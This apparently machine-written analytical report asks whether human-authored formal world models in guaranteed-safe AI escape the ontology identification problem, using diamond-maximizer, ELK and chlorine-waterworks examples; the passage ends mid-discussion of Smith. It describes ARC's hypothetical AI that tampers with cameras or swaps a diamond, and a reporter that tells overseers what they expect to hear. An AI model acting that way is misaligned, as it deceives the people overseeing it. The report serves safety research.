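# Whether human-authored formal world models avoid the ontology identification problem

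## The ontology identification problem and the parts of guaranteed-safe AI

An AI system that plans its actions needs a description of the world it acts in. The things, properties and relations in this description are its ontology, and any goal that people give the system has to be expressed in the same terms. The ontology identification problem is how to make such a goal refer to the intended things in the world when the system's description uses other terms, possibly ones that nobody knows. For example, a programmer can tell a system to protect a diamond only if something in the system's model represents the diamond. If the programmer cannot find that item, or if the system later adopts a better model without it, the goal no longer refers to what the programmer intended.

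The ontology identification problem comes from theoretical work on very capable AI, but it also matters for more practical research. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety relative to an explicit model of the world. Proponents expect that a model written in human terms will spare them from searching for concepts inside a trained network, but this is disputed.

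### The diamond maximizer

The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the site Eliezer Yudkowsky started to explain ideas in AI safety, uses diamond because its definition looks precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to settle what happiness or fairness is. The example also gives the machine unlimited computing power, so a failure cannot come from a lack of it.

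One candidate for the machine is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could compute its future inputs from its outputs, gives more weight to simple programs and to those that have predicted well, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The best of these programs may well contain a detailed simulation of the world. But people understand only the program's inputs and outputs. They know that certain output bits stand for webcam pixels, but they have no general rule for working out how much diamond the simulation contains. They could have AIXI maximize pictures of diamonds on its webcam, but it could do that without any real diamonds.

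An obvious fix is to restrict the programs. Suppose the programmers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent whose hypotheses all describe universes of classical atoms, where the number 6 marks a carbon atom and each atom has a list of the atoms it bonds with. The agent can then easily measure diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

Then the agent receives evidence for nuclei and quantum mechanics, which no universe of classical atoms explains directly. A technical tutorial on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, describes the likely consequence. The simplest atomic hypothesis that still fits the data is a universe containing a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then choose actions to increase the amount of diamond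 in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and what this would mean for ours is very unclear. Simply adding quantum hypotheses to those the agent considers does not help, because the hand-written counting function finds no 6s in a universe of quantum fields and returns zero there. The agent's choices therefore depend only on the small probability that carbon is still a basic ingredient of the world.

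The designers wanted the agent, on learning about nuclei, to take "carbon" to mean a nucleus with six protons and go on counting. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, but its article offers no candidate formula for it. Rebinding can also require a decision about what to value. For example, carbon-14 has six protons but eight neutrons instead of the usual six, so a new definition has to settle whether it counts. This matters little for diamonds, but similar decisions matter for people. Once a model describes persons as arrangements of brain regions and abilities, a chimpanzee has some of the parts and lacks others, so any new definition of "person" in terms of parts determines how much chimpanzees matter.

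The trouble would probably start before the system discovers any new physics. Arbital points out that a system is likely to find a more efficient way of encoding diamonds long before it discovers anything about what diamonds consist of. In the tutorial, a programmer tries to locate the concept of carbon by showing graphite and diamond to the webcam and watching which parts of the model respond. The system then revises its representation to save computation, and the programmer has to start over.

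An unsigned comment under the Arbital article calls the problem an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is within it, which the commenter considers a dead end for any real goal. The commenter argues that a system that had learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning to find the programmers again under a new physics. That may be right about general-purpose AI, but it is less reassuring for guaranteed-safe AI, because writing down a model and saying what is acceptable within it is central to the proposal.

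### Ontological crises

An earlier paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), treats the problem mathematically and introduces the term "ontological crisis". An agent faces such a crisis when it replaces the ontology in which people defined its goal. The goal may then have no clear meaning in the new ontology. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem.

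De Blanc also noted that a programmer who assigns values to states by hand has to understand the ontology. This is typically possible for an ontology the programmer designed, but not necessarily for one the agent learned. The case for guaranteed-safe AI relies on this observation. In this report, an authored model is an explicit model in a formal language, with named variables that people can read and check, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A learned model is stored in trained parameters, and nobody chose or named its internal variables.

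De Blanc's remedy for a crisis is to translate states of the new ontology back into the old one. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function, which gives every state of O₀ a value. Given a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, U(φ(s)) gives a value to every new state s. The map may be probabilistic and spread one new state over several old ones.

φ is hard to find. De Blanc worked with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looked for a φ and a return map φ⁻¹, not necessarily a true inverse, that let either model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give about the same prediction as the new model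 gives directly, or φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ. The two models should also agree on the sensor readings, A₀φ ≈ A₁, and both conditions should hold in the other direction too. A simple search then adjusts both maps, without using the state labels, to reduce the total mismatch, calculated as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

His test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent's model has four positions in a row, and the agent can step left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five positions. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the real corridor, and the position next to it, with its counterpart in the old model. It divided the middle position almost equally (0.503 to 0.496) between the old model's two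 inner positions. The right end keeps its value of 1, and every other position gets 0.

Most people would want that answer, but the example is an easy one for the method. The right end of the corridor has a unique sensor reading, so the condition on sensor readings largely determines how the goal is translated. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, limited it to one class of models with unchanging sensors and actions, and warned that the computation becomes intractable for large ontologies. He also considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal over sensor readings or a reward signal, which are described in the same terms even when the model changes. He found this unsatisfactory because a signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people care about, and an agent may manipulate it.

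### The vault and the reporter

The best-known machine-learning version of the problem starts from that gap between readings and things. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the many actuators of a vault with a diamond inside. Its core is a predictor, a trained model that takes in what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

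Some of those actions protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video looks equally good either way. But the predictor could hardly forecast the false picture correctly unless its internal variables somehow reflected the tampering, so the task is to extract that information from them.

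To do this, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second trained component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly where they cannot follow events. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and computes what a person would conclude from them. Both give the same answers on every training scene, so the training data do not favour either. Their answers differ when the camera shows a false picture. In an example from ARC's *ELK prize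 results*, the human simulator answers that the diamond is still on its pedestal, and the direct translator answers that it is not. If the human labellers make mistakes, the training data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and so gets a better training score.

Penalizing complexity can select the human simulator over the translator when the predictor is large enough. The translator does not have to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but it may have to grow with the predictor, whereas the size of the human simulator depends only on how people model the world. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more can also fail, because a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

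These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of any way it would fail, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that a reporter can go wrong in this way, but not how often one would. How hard it is to interpret real learned models is a separate, empirical question.

They also use "ontology identification" more narrowly than Arbital does, for the case where the learned model reasons using a probabilistic model that corresponds to the human one and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. They were unsure whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They thought a tidy mismatch, where people think in solid bodies and the machine computes in atoms, was a helpful picture but unlikely. They worried far more about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't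 recognise the machine's variables as abstractions at all.

### Decoding, grounding and maintenance

These examples combine three tasks that are better kept separate. Decoding means finding out what a system's internal variables mean. The reporter is meant to do this, and the programmer with the graphite and the webcam is trying to do it by hand. Grounding means tying a variable to its referent, the thing or quantity in the world that people intend it to stand for, by measurement, definition or a causal connection. The number 6 in the classical-atom agent needs no decoding because the programmers chose it, but in the agent's best hypothesis about our world it marks atoms that do not exist. Maintenance means keeping both the decoding and the grounding correct as the model changes, and de Blanc's φ is an attempt at that.

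Existing accounts divide the problem differently. Arbital separates an unknown representation, where people know what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model, from an unknown substrate, where they do not know what diamond ultimately consists of. This distinction is similar to the one between decoding and grounding, although grounding also includes more ordinary failures such as a broken sensor. Pärnpuu sorts cases by whether the level of detail changes, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic theory, or the context changes, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. Both belong mainly under maintenance. Pärnpuu added in 2016 that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers either fixed the representation themselves or stepped in when it needed changing. Programmers can do either only if they can read the representation.

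### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build guaranteed-safe AI out of three components. The example of a small waterworks illustrates what each one does. A controller decides how much chlorine to add to a town's water. All the numbers in the example, including the limits, are illustrative assumptions.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the AI system's outputs. Here it is a single equation, C = D·exp(−kT), where D is the dose, k the rate at which chlorine decays, T the time the water takes to reach the tap and C the concentration on arrival. A dose of 2 mg/L, a k of 0.05 per hour and a T of 24 hours give 2·exp(−1.2), or about 0.6 mg/L. This is a drastic simplification, since a real network has many branches and chlorine decays at different rates in different branches. The formal definition is more general. It makes the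 world model a function from a state of the world and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. One distribution is enough to represent ordinary chance, but a set can also represent Knightian uncertainty, to which no single probability applies. If the engineers know only that k lies between 0.03 and 0.09, with no grounds for favouring any value in that range, the model can keep a distribution for every value. Such a set is called a credal set, and the usual practice is to judge it by its worst member. The definition also lists states and observations separately, which distinguishes the chlorine in the water from the reading on a chlorine sensor.

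A safety specification is a formal statement, in the world model's variables, of which outcomes are acceptable. For the controller, it might require that C stays between 0.2 and 4 mg/L with a probability of at least 99.9%, because too little chlorine lets microbes survive the journey and too much is itself hazardous. Formally, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that no pressure remains to push further. In this respect the controller differs from the diamond maximizer. Still, the specification refers only to C, which is a proxy for what the townspeople want, water that does not make them ill. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop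 tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

The verifier checks a proof or bound showing that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Suppose the controller always doses 2 mg/L and T varies with demand. The upper limit is safe because decay can only lower the concentration. C drops below 0.2 when kT exceeds the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. At the worst decay rate in the credal set, 0.09 per hour, this happens to water that has spent more than about 25.6 hours in the pipes. The verifier then has to confirm that, under the model's distribution of travel times, at most one part in a thousand of the water takes that long. Few real problems are this simple, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof concise enough for people to read and check. They consider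 only levels 8 to 10 to give strong guarantees, and even these hold only relative to the model. In a simple case, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1−ε)ⁿ about the real world. With an hourly dose for a week and an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 85%. The proof does not provide ε, so the engineers have to get it from another source.

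Decoding takes no work in this example, because an engineer chose the letter C and wrote down what it means. Grounding takes sensors, or a chemist with a test kit, at enough of the town's taps. Maintenance becomes an issue when somebody improves the model. Suppose the waterworks begins to add ammonia, which binds some of the chlorine into weaker but longer-lasting compounds. The engineers then rewrite the model with one variable for free chlorine and another for combined chlorine. The specification still refers to C, which is not in the new model. The old equation doesn't determine whether the lower limit of 0.2 applies to free chlorine alone or to the sum of the two, so someone has to decide.

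## The argument that an explicit model removes the need to decode

The waterworks engineers had no decoding to do, and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want the same advantage on a far larger scale.

### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) is the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed a plan for using powerful AI to end the period of acute risk from AI without creating new catastrophic risks. The plan has separate AI services do work that a single network might otherwise do all at once. Some services build a world model from scientific data and help people express what they want, others use the model to plan, and others act in real time. Dalrymple has since called the post largely outdated, but it contains his most direct comparison between building a readable model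 and decoding an unreadable one.

The plan depends on what davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, developers can train a world model that covers the critical processes accurately enough for the plan to work, and a group of people can fully understand that model in the way people understand existing science. The model would use credal sets to represent Knightian uncertainty. davidad admitted that the hypothesis was speculative, but he found it "much more plausible" than eliciting latent knowledge from an end-to-end policy, a single trained system that goes straight from observations to actions. MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, shows that separating the model from the planning can work, but its developers did not train the model to be interpretable.

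He gave no estimate for either, but he explained part of his reasoning in the comments. Let L be what a machine has learned, and W its large effects on the world. An end-to-end policy is a direct map e from L to W. He proposed building e from two maps, f from L to H and g from H to W, where H is what people understand. Anything that doesn't fit into H is lost at the first step and cannot influence the second. He thought this was likely to work for world models but not for policies, because even a world with simple rules, such as the game of Go, can have winning policies that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. They add that whether an interpretable model is easier to create than an interpretable policy is an empirical question in any given domain.

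Board games are a favourable example, though. People invented the rules of chess, so they were complete and in human terms from the start, and f has nothing to discard. An ecosystem has no human-written rules, so discarding whatever people cannot understand may make the model less accurate. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is in effect the assumption that the discarded parts do not matter for safety. The map f also translates machine-learned terms into human ones, which is close to what ARC wanted its reporter to do. davidad acknowledged that the two research programmes overlap, for example in pinpointing gaps between the human-intelligible ontology and the machine-learned one.

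Davidad proposes to make the translation manageable by having AI services write formal models "inspired by human ideas" from the outset, which would reduce the human work to something like code review. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that he proofread, describes people verifying the model line by line. Kolly and Segerie are blunter than he is about the underlying assumption that reverse-engineering an arbitrary model will not be feasible and that constructing an understandable one step by step would be easier.

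In 2023 he published *A list of core AI safety problems*, which lists thirteen problems and proposes a solution to each. Ontology identification is not among them, but two of the solutions bear on it. One addresses the difficulty of specifying what people value by specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. He admits that this is still hard because it requires "bridging between high-level human concepts and the causal mechanisms in the world". AI systems would help to formalize scientific models, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and the relations between these levels. A specification in everyday terms would then have a "fully explainable grounding" in physical phenomena, which he expects to remain stable even if AI changes the world dramatically. If the specification mentioned a strawberry, the bridging relations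 would have to define which arrangements of molecules count as one.

The other entry concerns plans that are too complex for people to check. He hopes that a team of people can check the ontology and the specification instead, since scientific principles are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. So in his view an explicit model still has to be grounded, and people can do that work with the help of AI, in a language they can read.

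### Five premises

None of these texts sets the argument out step by step. Put together from them, it has five premises:

1. People write the safety specification over variables that they chose.
2. They know what those variables mean.
3. The verifier uses only the world model to work out what the AI system's behaviour would lead to, so nobody has to read the system's own concepts.
4. The model is accurate enough, and its uncertainty is stated.
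5. All this stays true as the model grows.

Premise 1 is easiest to see in an example. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) sketches a specification that compares two runs of the same world model. In one the AI controller acts, and in the other it does nothing, while everything unknown about the world is the same in both. The requirement is

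P(some person v is harmed if the AI acts, and v is not harmed if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

An explicit world model lets people define "harmed" in the modelling language and use it in a specification like any other variable. Without the model, a specification could only constrain the system's inputs and outputs, and harm to a person is not an input or an output.

Guaranteed-safe AI does not require people to define every term by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. At Level 3, people write specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. A Level 4 specification is a logical formula that uses uninterpreted neural networks to tie certain human concepts to physical states. If such a network defined "harmed", people would have chosen its name and perhaps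 its training examples, but, much like the people who train ARC's reporter, they could not tell by inspecting it what it responds to.

The case for premise 2 is that people must audit the model before anyone can trust it. Dalrymple calls the audited models the "root of trust" for the whole certification, and infers that the modelling language must be human-understandable. But he also writes that this language "cannot be hard-coded by humans". He wants a meta-ontology, a framework in which people and AI systems can write many different ontologies, as they already can with differential equations. People would therefore have approved most of the variables in such a model rather than chosen them, which is a weaker condition. The framework itself may be hard to read. Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of the infra-Bayesian mathematics the plan relies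 on, estimated that only three people in the world fully understood her series of posts about it. Even when people do choose a variable, it is disputed whether a name and a definition are enough to determine what it refers to.

Premise 3 is the best supported of the five. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the verifier as taking two inputs, a policy and a world model, so it does not matter what concepts the system uses to compute the policy. They say explicitly that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. An automatic checker also has an advantage over a human interpreter because it works with the whole network, not just the parts people can understand.

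The proof can use learned abstractions without undermining the premise. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* objected that a realistic model has too many states to check unless the verifier first groups similar ones. Dalrymple agreed that grouping is critical and expected the groups to be "mostly if not entirely learned". Nobody would have to know what the groups mean, provided the certificate proves that the simplified model gives valid bounds for the full one.

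But premise 3 restricts specifications to outcomes in the world model, and decoding is avoidable only under that restriction. A chatbot's developers might instead want to require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, because that seems simpler than modelling the effects of all possible advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models.

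Premise 4 requires the model to cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also err towards including too many possible outcomes. Critics doubt that anyone can do this without making the bounds too loose to be useful, and one commenter under the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea "risible".

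Premise 5 concerns maintenance, which the 2022 plan already provided for in part. davidad noted that preferences written for one causal model will need "rebasing" when that model changes. Programmers use the term for reapplying their edits on top of a new version of the underlying code. Software usually reports a conflict when a code merge fails, but somebody still had to decide what the old limit meant when the waterworks replaced C with free and combined chlorine. The premise becomes harder to defend as AI systems write more of the model, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now envisages "fleets of AI agents" producing formally verified artifacts.

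### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Two conclusions can follow from the premises. The weak conclusion is that no decoding is needed, because people can state a specification and have a system checked against it without finding out what any learned variable means. The strong conclusion is that the whole ontology identification problem is gone, so the specification also refers to the intended things in the world and will continue to do so.

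The weak conclusion needs premises 1 to 3. The verifier doesn't depend on the AI system's concepts, so nobody has to decode the system. Nobody has to decode the world model either, because its authors chose the variables and know what they mean. This holds even if the model is inaccurate. If the waterworks engineers had the decay rate badly wrong, their proof would be worthless, but they still wouldn't have to decode anything. Premise 5 matters only if people want to keep avoiding decoding as the model grows.

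The strong conclusion needs all five premises, and it needs a stronger reading of premise 2. For the weak conclusion, the engineers only have to know what they intend C to stand for, but for the strong one, C must actually stand for that in the system as built. Suppose a contractor fits the chlorine sensor at the treatment plant instead of at the tap, and the software stores its readings as C. The engineers still know what they meant by C, but its value is now the chlorine concentration at the plant. Much of the argument's appeal comes from confusing these two senses of knowing what a variable means.

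*Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* distinguishes ontology identification, in the narrow sense of eliciting a neural network's ontology, from ontology mismatch, the problem of translating human concepts and values into that ontology. An authored model could spare people both tasks, since nobody has to read the network's concepts or express a goal in them. People would still have to establish how the human model relates to the world, which is easy to overlook because existing terms such as these don't cover it.

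The proponents do not claim the strong conclusion outright, and they need it less because their goals are modest. Kolly and Segerie give the example that you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels, even if you have no deep understanding of music. People already know how to measure sound pressure, so a specification of this kind comes fairly close to the strong conclusion, but no comparable instrument measures whether someone has been "harmed".

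One claim in the 2022 post does seem to need the strong conclusion. davidad expected that if any of his hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, and the attempt would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is plausible if developers cannot build a readable model, or if the search for a proof finds nothing. But they would get no such warning if a variable were tied to the wrong thing, because the proof succeeds regardless of what the variable stands for.

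### World-model levels 0 to 5

How far premises 1 and 2 hold depends on how people obtain the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The scale uses causal models. These show which variables influence which others, so they can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

| Level | World model | Authored or learned |
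|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI system | Neither |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Learned |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by people | A learned generator, whose output may be readable |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited | Authored |
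| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Usually authored |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Neither |

A rule that the chlorine controller never orders a dose above 4 mg/L, whatever its sensors report, would be a simple case of Level 5. Checking it doesn't require a model of the pipes. But the rule covers only the order the controller sends, so somebody still has to make sure the pump delivers the amount ordered.

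The scale measures trust, which only partly matches whether a model was authored or learned. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models, such as aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators, at Level 4 or 5. This seems too high by their own definitions, because Level 5 has no world model and Level 4 requires derivation from physics, which hardly any epidemic simulator has. Most hand-written models would belong at Level 3, and only after a full audit.

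The argument fails most clearly at Level 1. A black-box simulator has no variable that people chose to represent "diamond" or "harmed", so they would have to find one inside it before they could write the specification. ARC's predictor is effectively a Level 1 world model. If a guaranteed-safe system used one, premise 3 would still hold, because people could leave the AI system that plans the actions undecoded, but they would have to decode the world model.

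Dalrymple and colleagues concede that fully manual modelling may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In such cases, they write, the model has to be machine-learned or generated automatically in some other way. One of the two main routes they describe is to have large language models write probabilistic programs, which include random choices and can therefore represent uncertain processes. The resulting model would be at Level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect such programs to be interpretable by default if the language models learned from code by human programmers, and they see predictive accuracy as a main challenge.

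The other route is to learn a distribution over theories directly from data, which gives Level 2, or Level 4 if the model passes further checks. To keep the theories readable, the proposal is to favour those that a system can convert into natural language and back with little error. This test is sensible but does not fully establish premise 2. A low error shows that the system can recover the theory from the wording, but a person might understand the same words differently.

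People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since it would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead that the model allow each person a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier show that the specification holds for all of them. In the waterworks, the engineers could let households draw any amount of water that the pipes can carry, without modelling why they use it. This works well when people are a source of disturbance, but it is less helpful when the specification concerns what happens to them, because somebody still has to define "harmed" for every one of those behaviours. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would begin to construct sound bounds on human psychology.

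*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later essay in which co-author Nora Ammann defends the paper, narrows the claim. It recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and rejects it for chatbots. It also opposes fully automating the modelling, to keep AI errors and deliberate sabotage out of the model. Within these limits, Level 3 models are a realistic aim and the weak conclusion is fairly secure, but the argument then covers few of the settings for which the diamond maximizer and ARC's vault were meant as warnings.

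### The reply that every strategy needs assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. Second, the most worrying scenarios depend on an AI system being able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, a sufficiently accurate model of the world should be possible too. Third, any strategy for making AI safe has to rely on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes these beliefs explicit.

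The last point is a strong answer to doubts about accuracy, at least when the critics favour another strategy. Someone who relies on testing assumes that conditions after deployment will resemble the tests, and seldom writes down exactly how. With an explicit model, a regulator can find the assumed decay rate and dispute it. But the assumptions may still be false, and some other strategies may need less demanding ones. Ammann claims only that it is "not immediately clear" that guaranteed-safe AI requires more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than its rivals do.

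The answer about complicated plans supports premise 4 but weakens premise 2. A capable AI system would need an accurate model of the world, but that model could be written in terms no person can understand, which is the situation ARC's vault example starts from. The argument needs an accurate model that people can also understand.

A harder objection to meet is that a formal model does not establish what its variables refer to. The statement that C is at least 0.2 mg/L could be false of the chlorine at the taps, or it could be true of something else. Writing the statement formally lets people check for the first failure by comparing it with measurements. The second failure concerns the link between C and the chlorine, which is not one of the model's equations. The engineers can add a comment that C means free chlorine at the tap, but the verifier ignores comments. They can also add equations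 that relate C to molecules and sensors, but then the same question arises about the new variables.

Explicitness still helps a little. A chemist who reads the comment may ask whether the limit was meant for free or total chlorine, and nobody can ask that about an unnamed variable in a network. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can also reply, correctly, that every strategy has to connect words or signals with things. People who train an AI system on human approval, for example, rely on the approval tracking what they care about. But if every strategy shares this difficulty, guaranteed-safe AI does too, so the reply works as a defense against rival approaches only if its defenders give up the claim that an explicit model avoids the difficulty.

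Ammann's main answer to the complaint that a model is not the real world is sound overapproximation. For example, a model can include only the claim that a system's temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be correct without being precise. The technique handles uncertainty about values and, to some extent, uncertainty about meaning. Suppose the engineers cannot find out whether the limits of 0.2 and 4 mg/L were meant for free chlorine or for free and combined chlorine together. They can require at least 0.2 mg/L of free chlorine and at most 4 mg/L of both together, which satisfies either reading. However, this may leave no permitted dose if the ammonia binds nearly all the chlorine. The technique also covers only readings that somebody has thought of and written into the specification.

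Both the paper and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. It would catch many wrong values and some wrong referents. But suppose the town's test kits measure free and combined chlorine together, while the limit was meant for free chlorine alone. A model fitted to the kits' readings would keep predicting them well, so the monitor would raise no alarm as the free chlorine ran out.

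## Variable names and what they refer to

The verifier doesn't use the engineers' descriptions of the variables in the waterworks model. An engineer chose the letter C and wrote "chlorine at the tap" beside it, but the engineers could replace those words with any others without affecting any proof. Premise 2, that people know what the model's variables mean, seems almost too obvious to question here because the engineers wrote the descriptions themselves.

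### Wishful mnemonics

Suggestive names have long misled AI researchers. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics". Programmers create one when they name part of a program after what they hope it does, and then treat the name as evidence that it does it. One of his examples is a program whose main loop is called "UNDERSTAND". The name makes it sound as if the loop understands something, though the programmer hasn't shown that it does, and McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

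He proposed the same test for stored knowledge. AI programs of the time often used semantic networks, in which nodes stand for concepts and links for the relations between them. Such a program might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), although the HAPPINESS node contains nothing except its name. McDermott suggested replacing key names with gensyms, meaningless symbols generated by Lisp. The result, IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), looks less impressive. In the essay *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky replaces all the names and gets G1071(G1072, G1073), which could be about anything. He observes that the deleted names "don't grow back", because nothing else in the program would let a reader recover them.

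Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. A high score on a reading benchmark leads to headlines about computers that read better than people. Developers can make the same mistake with safety specifications. If they name a condition "no person is harmed" and the verifier proves it, they will be tempted to announce that the system harms nobody. The temptation is greatest for Level 4 specifications, in which an uninterpreted neural network may define "harmed".

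### The chlorine model without its names

The waterworks model, C = D·exp(−kT), becomes

G1 = G2·exp(−G3·G4)

when gensyms replace the names. The same equation describes a drug clearing from the blood and a capacitor discharging through a resistor.

| Label | Water pipe | Bloodstream | Capacitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Chlorine on arrival | Drug concentration now | Voltage now |
| G2 | Dose | Concentration just after the injection | Starting voltage |
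| G3 | Decay rate | Rate at which the body removes the drug | 1 / (resistance × capacitance) |
| G4 | Time in the pipes | Time since the injection | Time since the discharge began |

If G2 is 2, G3 is 0.05 per hour and G4 is 24 hours, then G1 is about 0.6 in every column. The unit is milligrams per litre for the chlorine and the drug, and volts for the capacitor. Even the specification could stay the same, since limits of 0.2 and 4 mg/L would make sense for a drug that does nothing at low concentrations and is toxic at high ones.

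The proof stays the same too. To keep it short, suppose that no water spends more than 25.5 hours in the pipes. The engineers can then prove the lower limit in four steps:

1. By assumption, G2 = 2, G3 lies between 0 and 0.09, and G4 lies between 0 and 25.5.
2. Therefore G3·G4 is at most 2.295.
3. Since exp(−x) decreases as x increases, exp(−G3·G4) is at least exp(−2.295), which is slightly more than 0.1.
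4. Therefore G1 is more than 0.2.

None of these steps uses the fact that G1 is chlorine. This is true of formal proofs in general. Every line of a formal proof is an assumption, an axiom, or a consequence of earlier lines under a fixed rule. The rules depend on where symbols occur and which of them are the same, but not on how anyone spells them. For example, one rule allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", whatever P and Q are. So if someone renames every variable consistently, and never gives two variables the same new name, each valid step remains a valid step. Let Γ be the assumptions, φ the conclusion and ρ the renaming, and let ⊢ mean that the formula on the right has a proof from the assumptions on the left. Then

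Γ ⊢ φ if and only if ρ(Γ) ⊢ ρ(φ).

The argument just given proves one direction, and the other follows by changing the names back. Symbols such as exp and the numerals keep their names because the verifier has axioms about them.

A successful proof is therefore no evidence that C refers to the chlorine at the tap, since the same proof would have succeeded if C had referred to something else. The proof remained valid even though the contractor fitted the sensor at the treatment plant rather than at the tap. A larger model would fit fewer other systems by accident, because a water network and a bloodstream are unlikely to share hundreds of equations, but it is disputed whether any number of equations alone could determine what the variables refer to.

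### Smith's two relations

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a more general version of this point in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He began with a false alarm from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officials assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith concluded that a proof that the warning software was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

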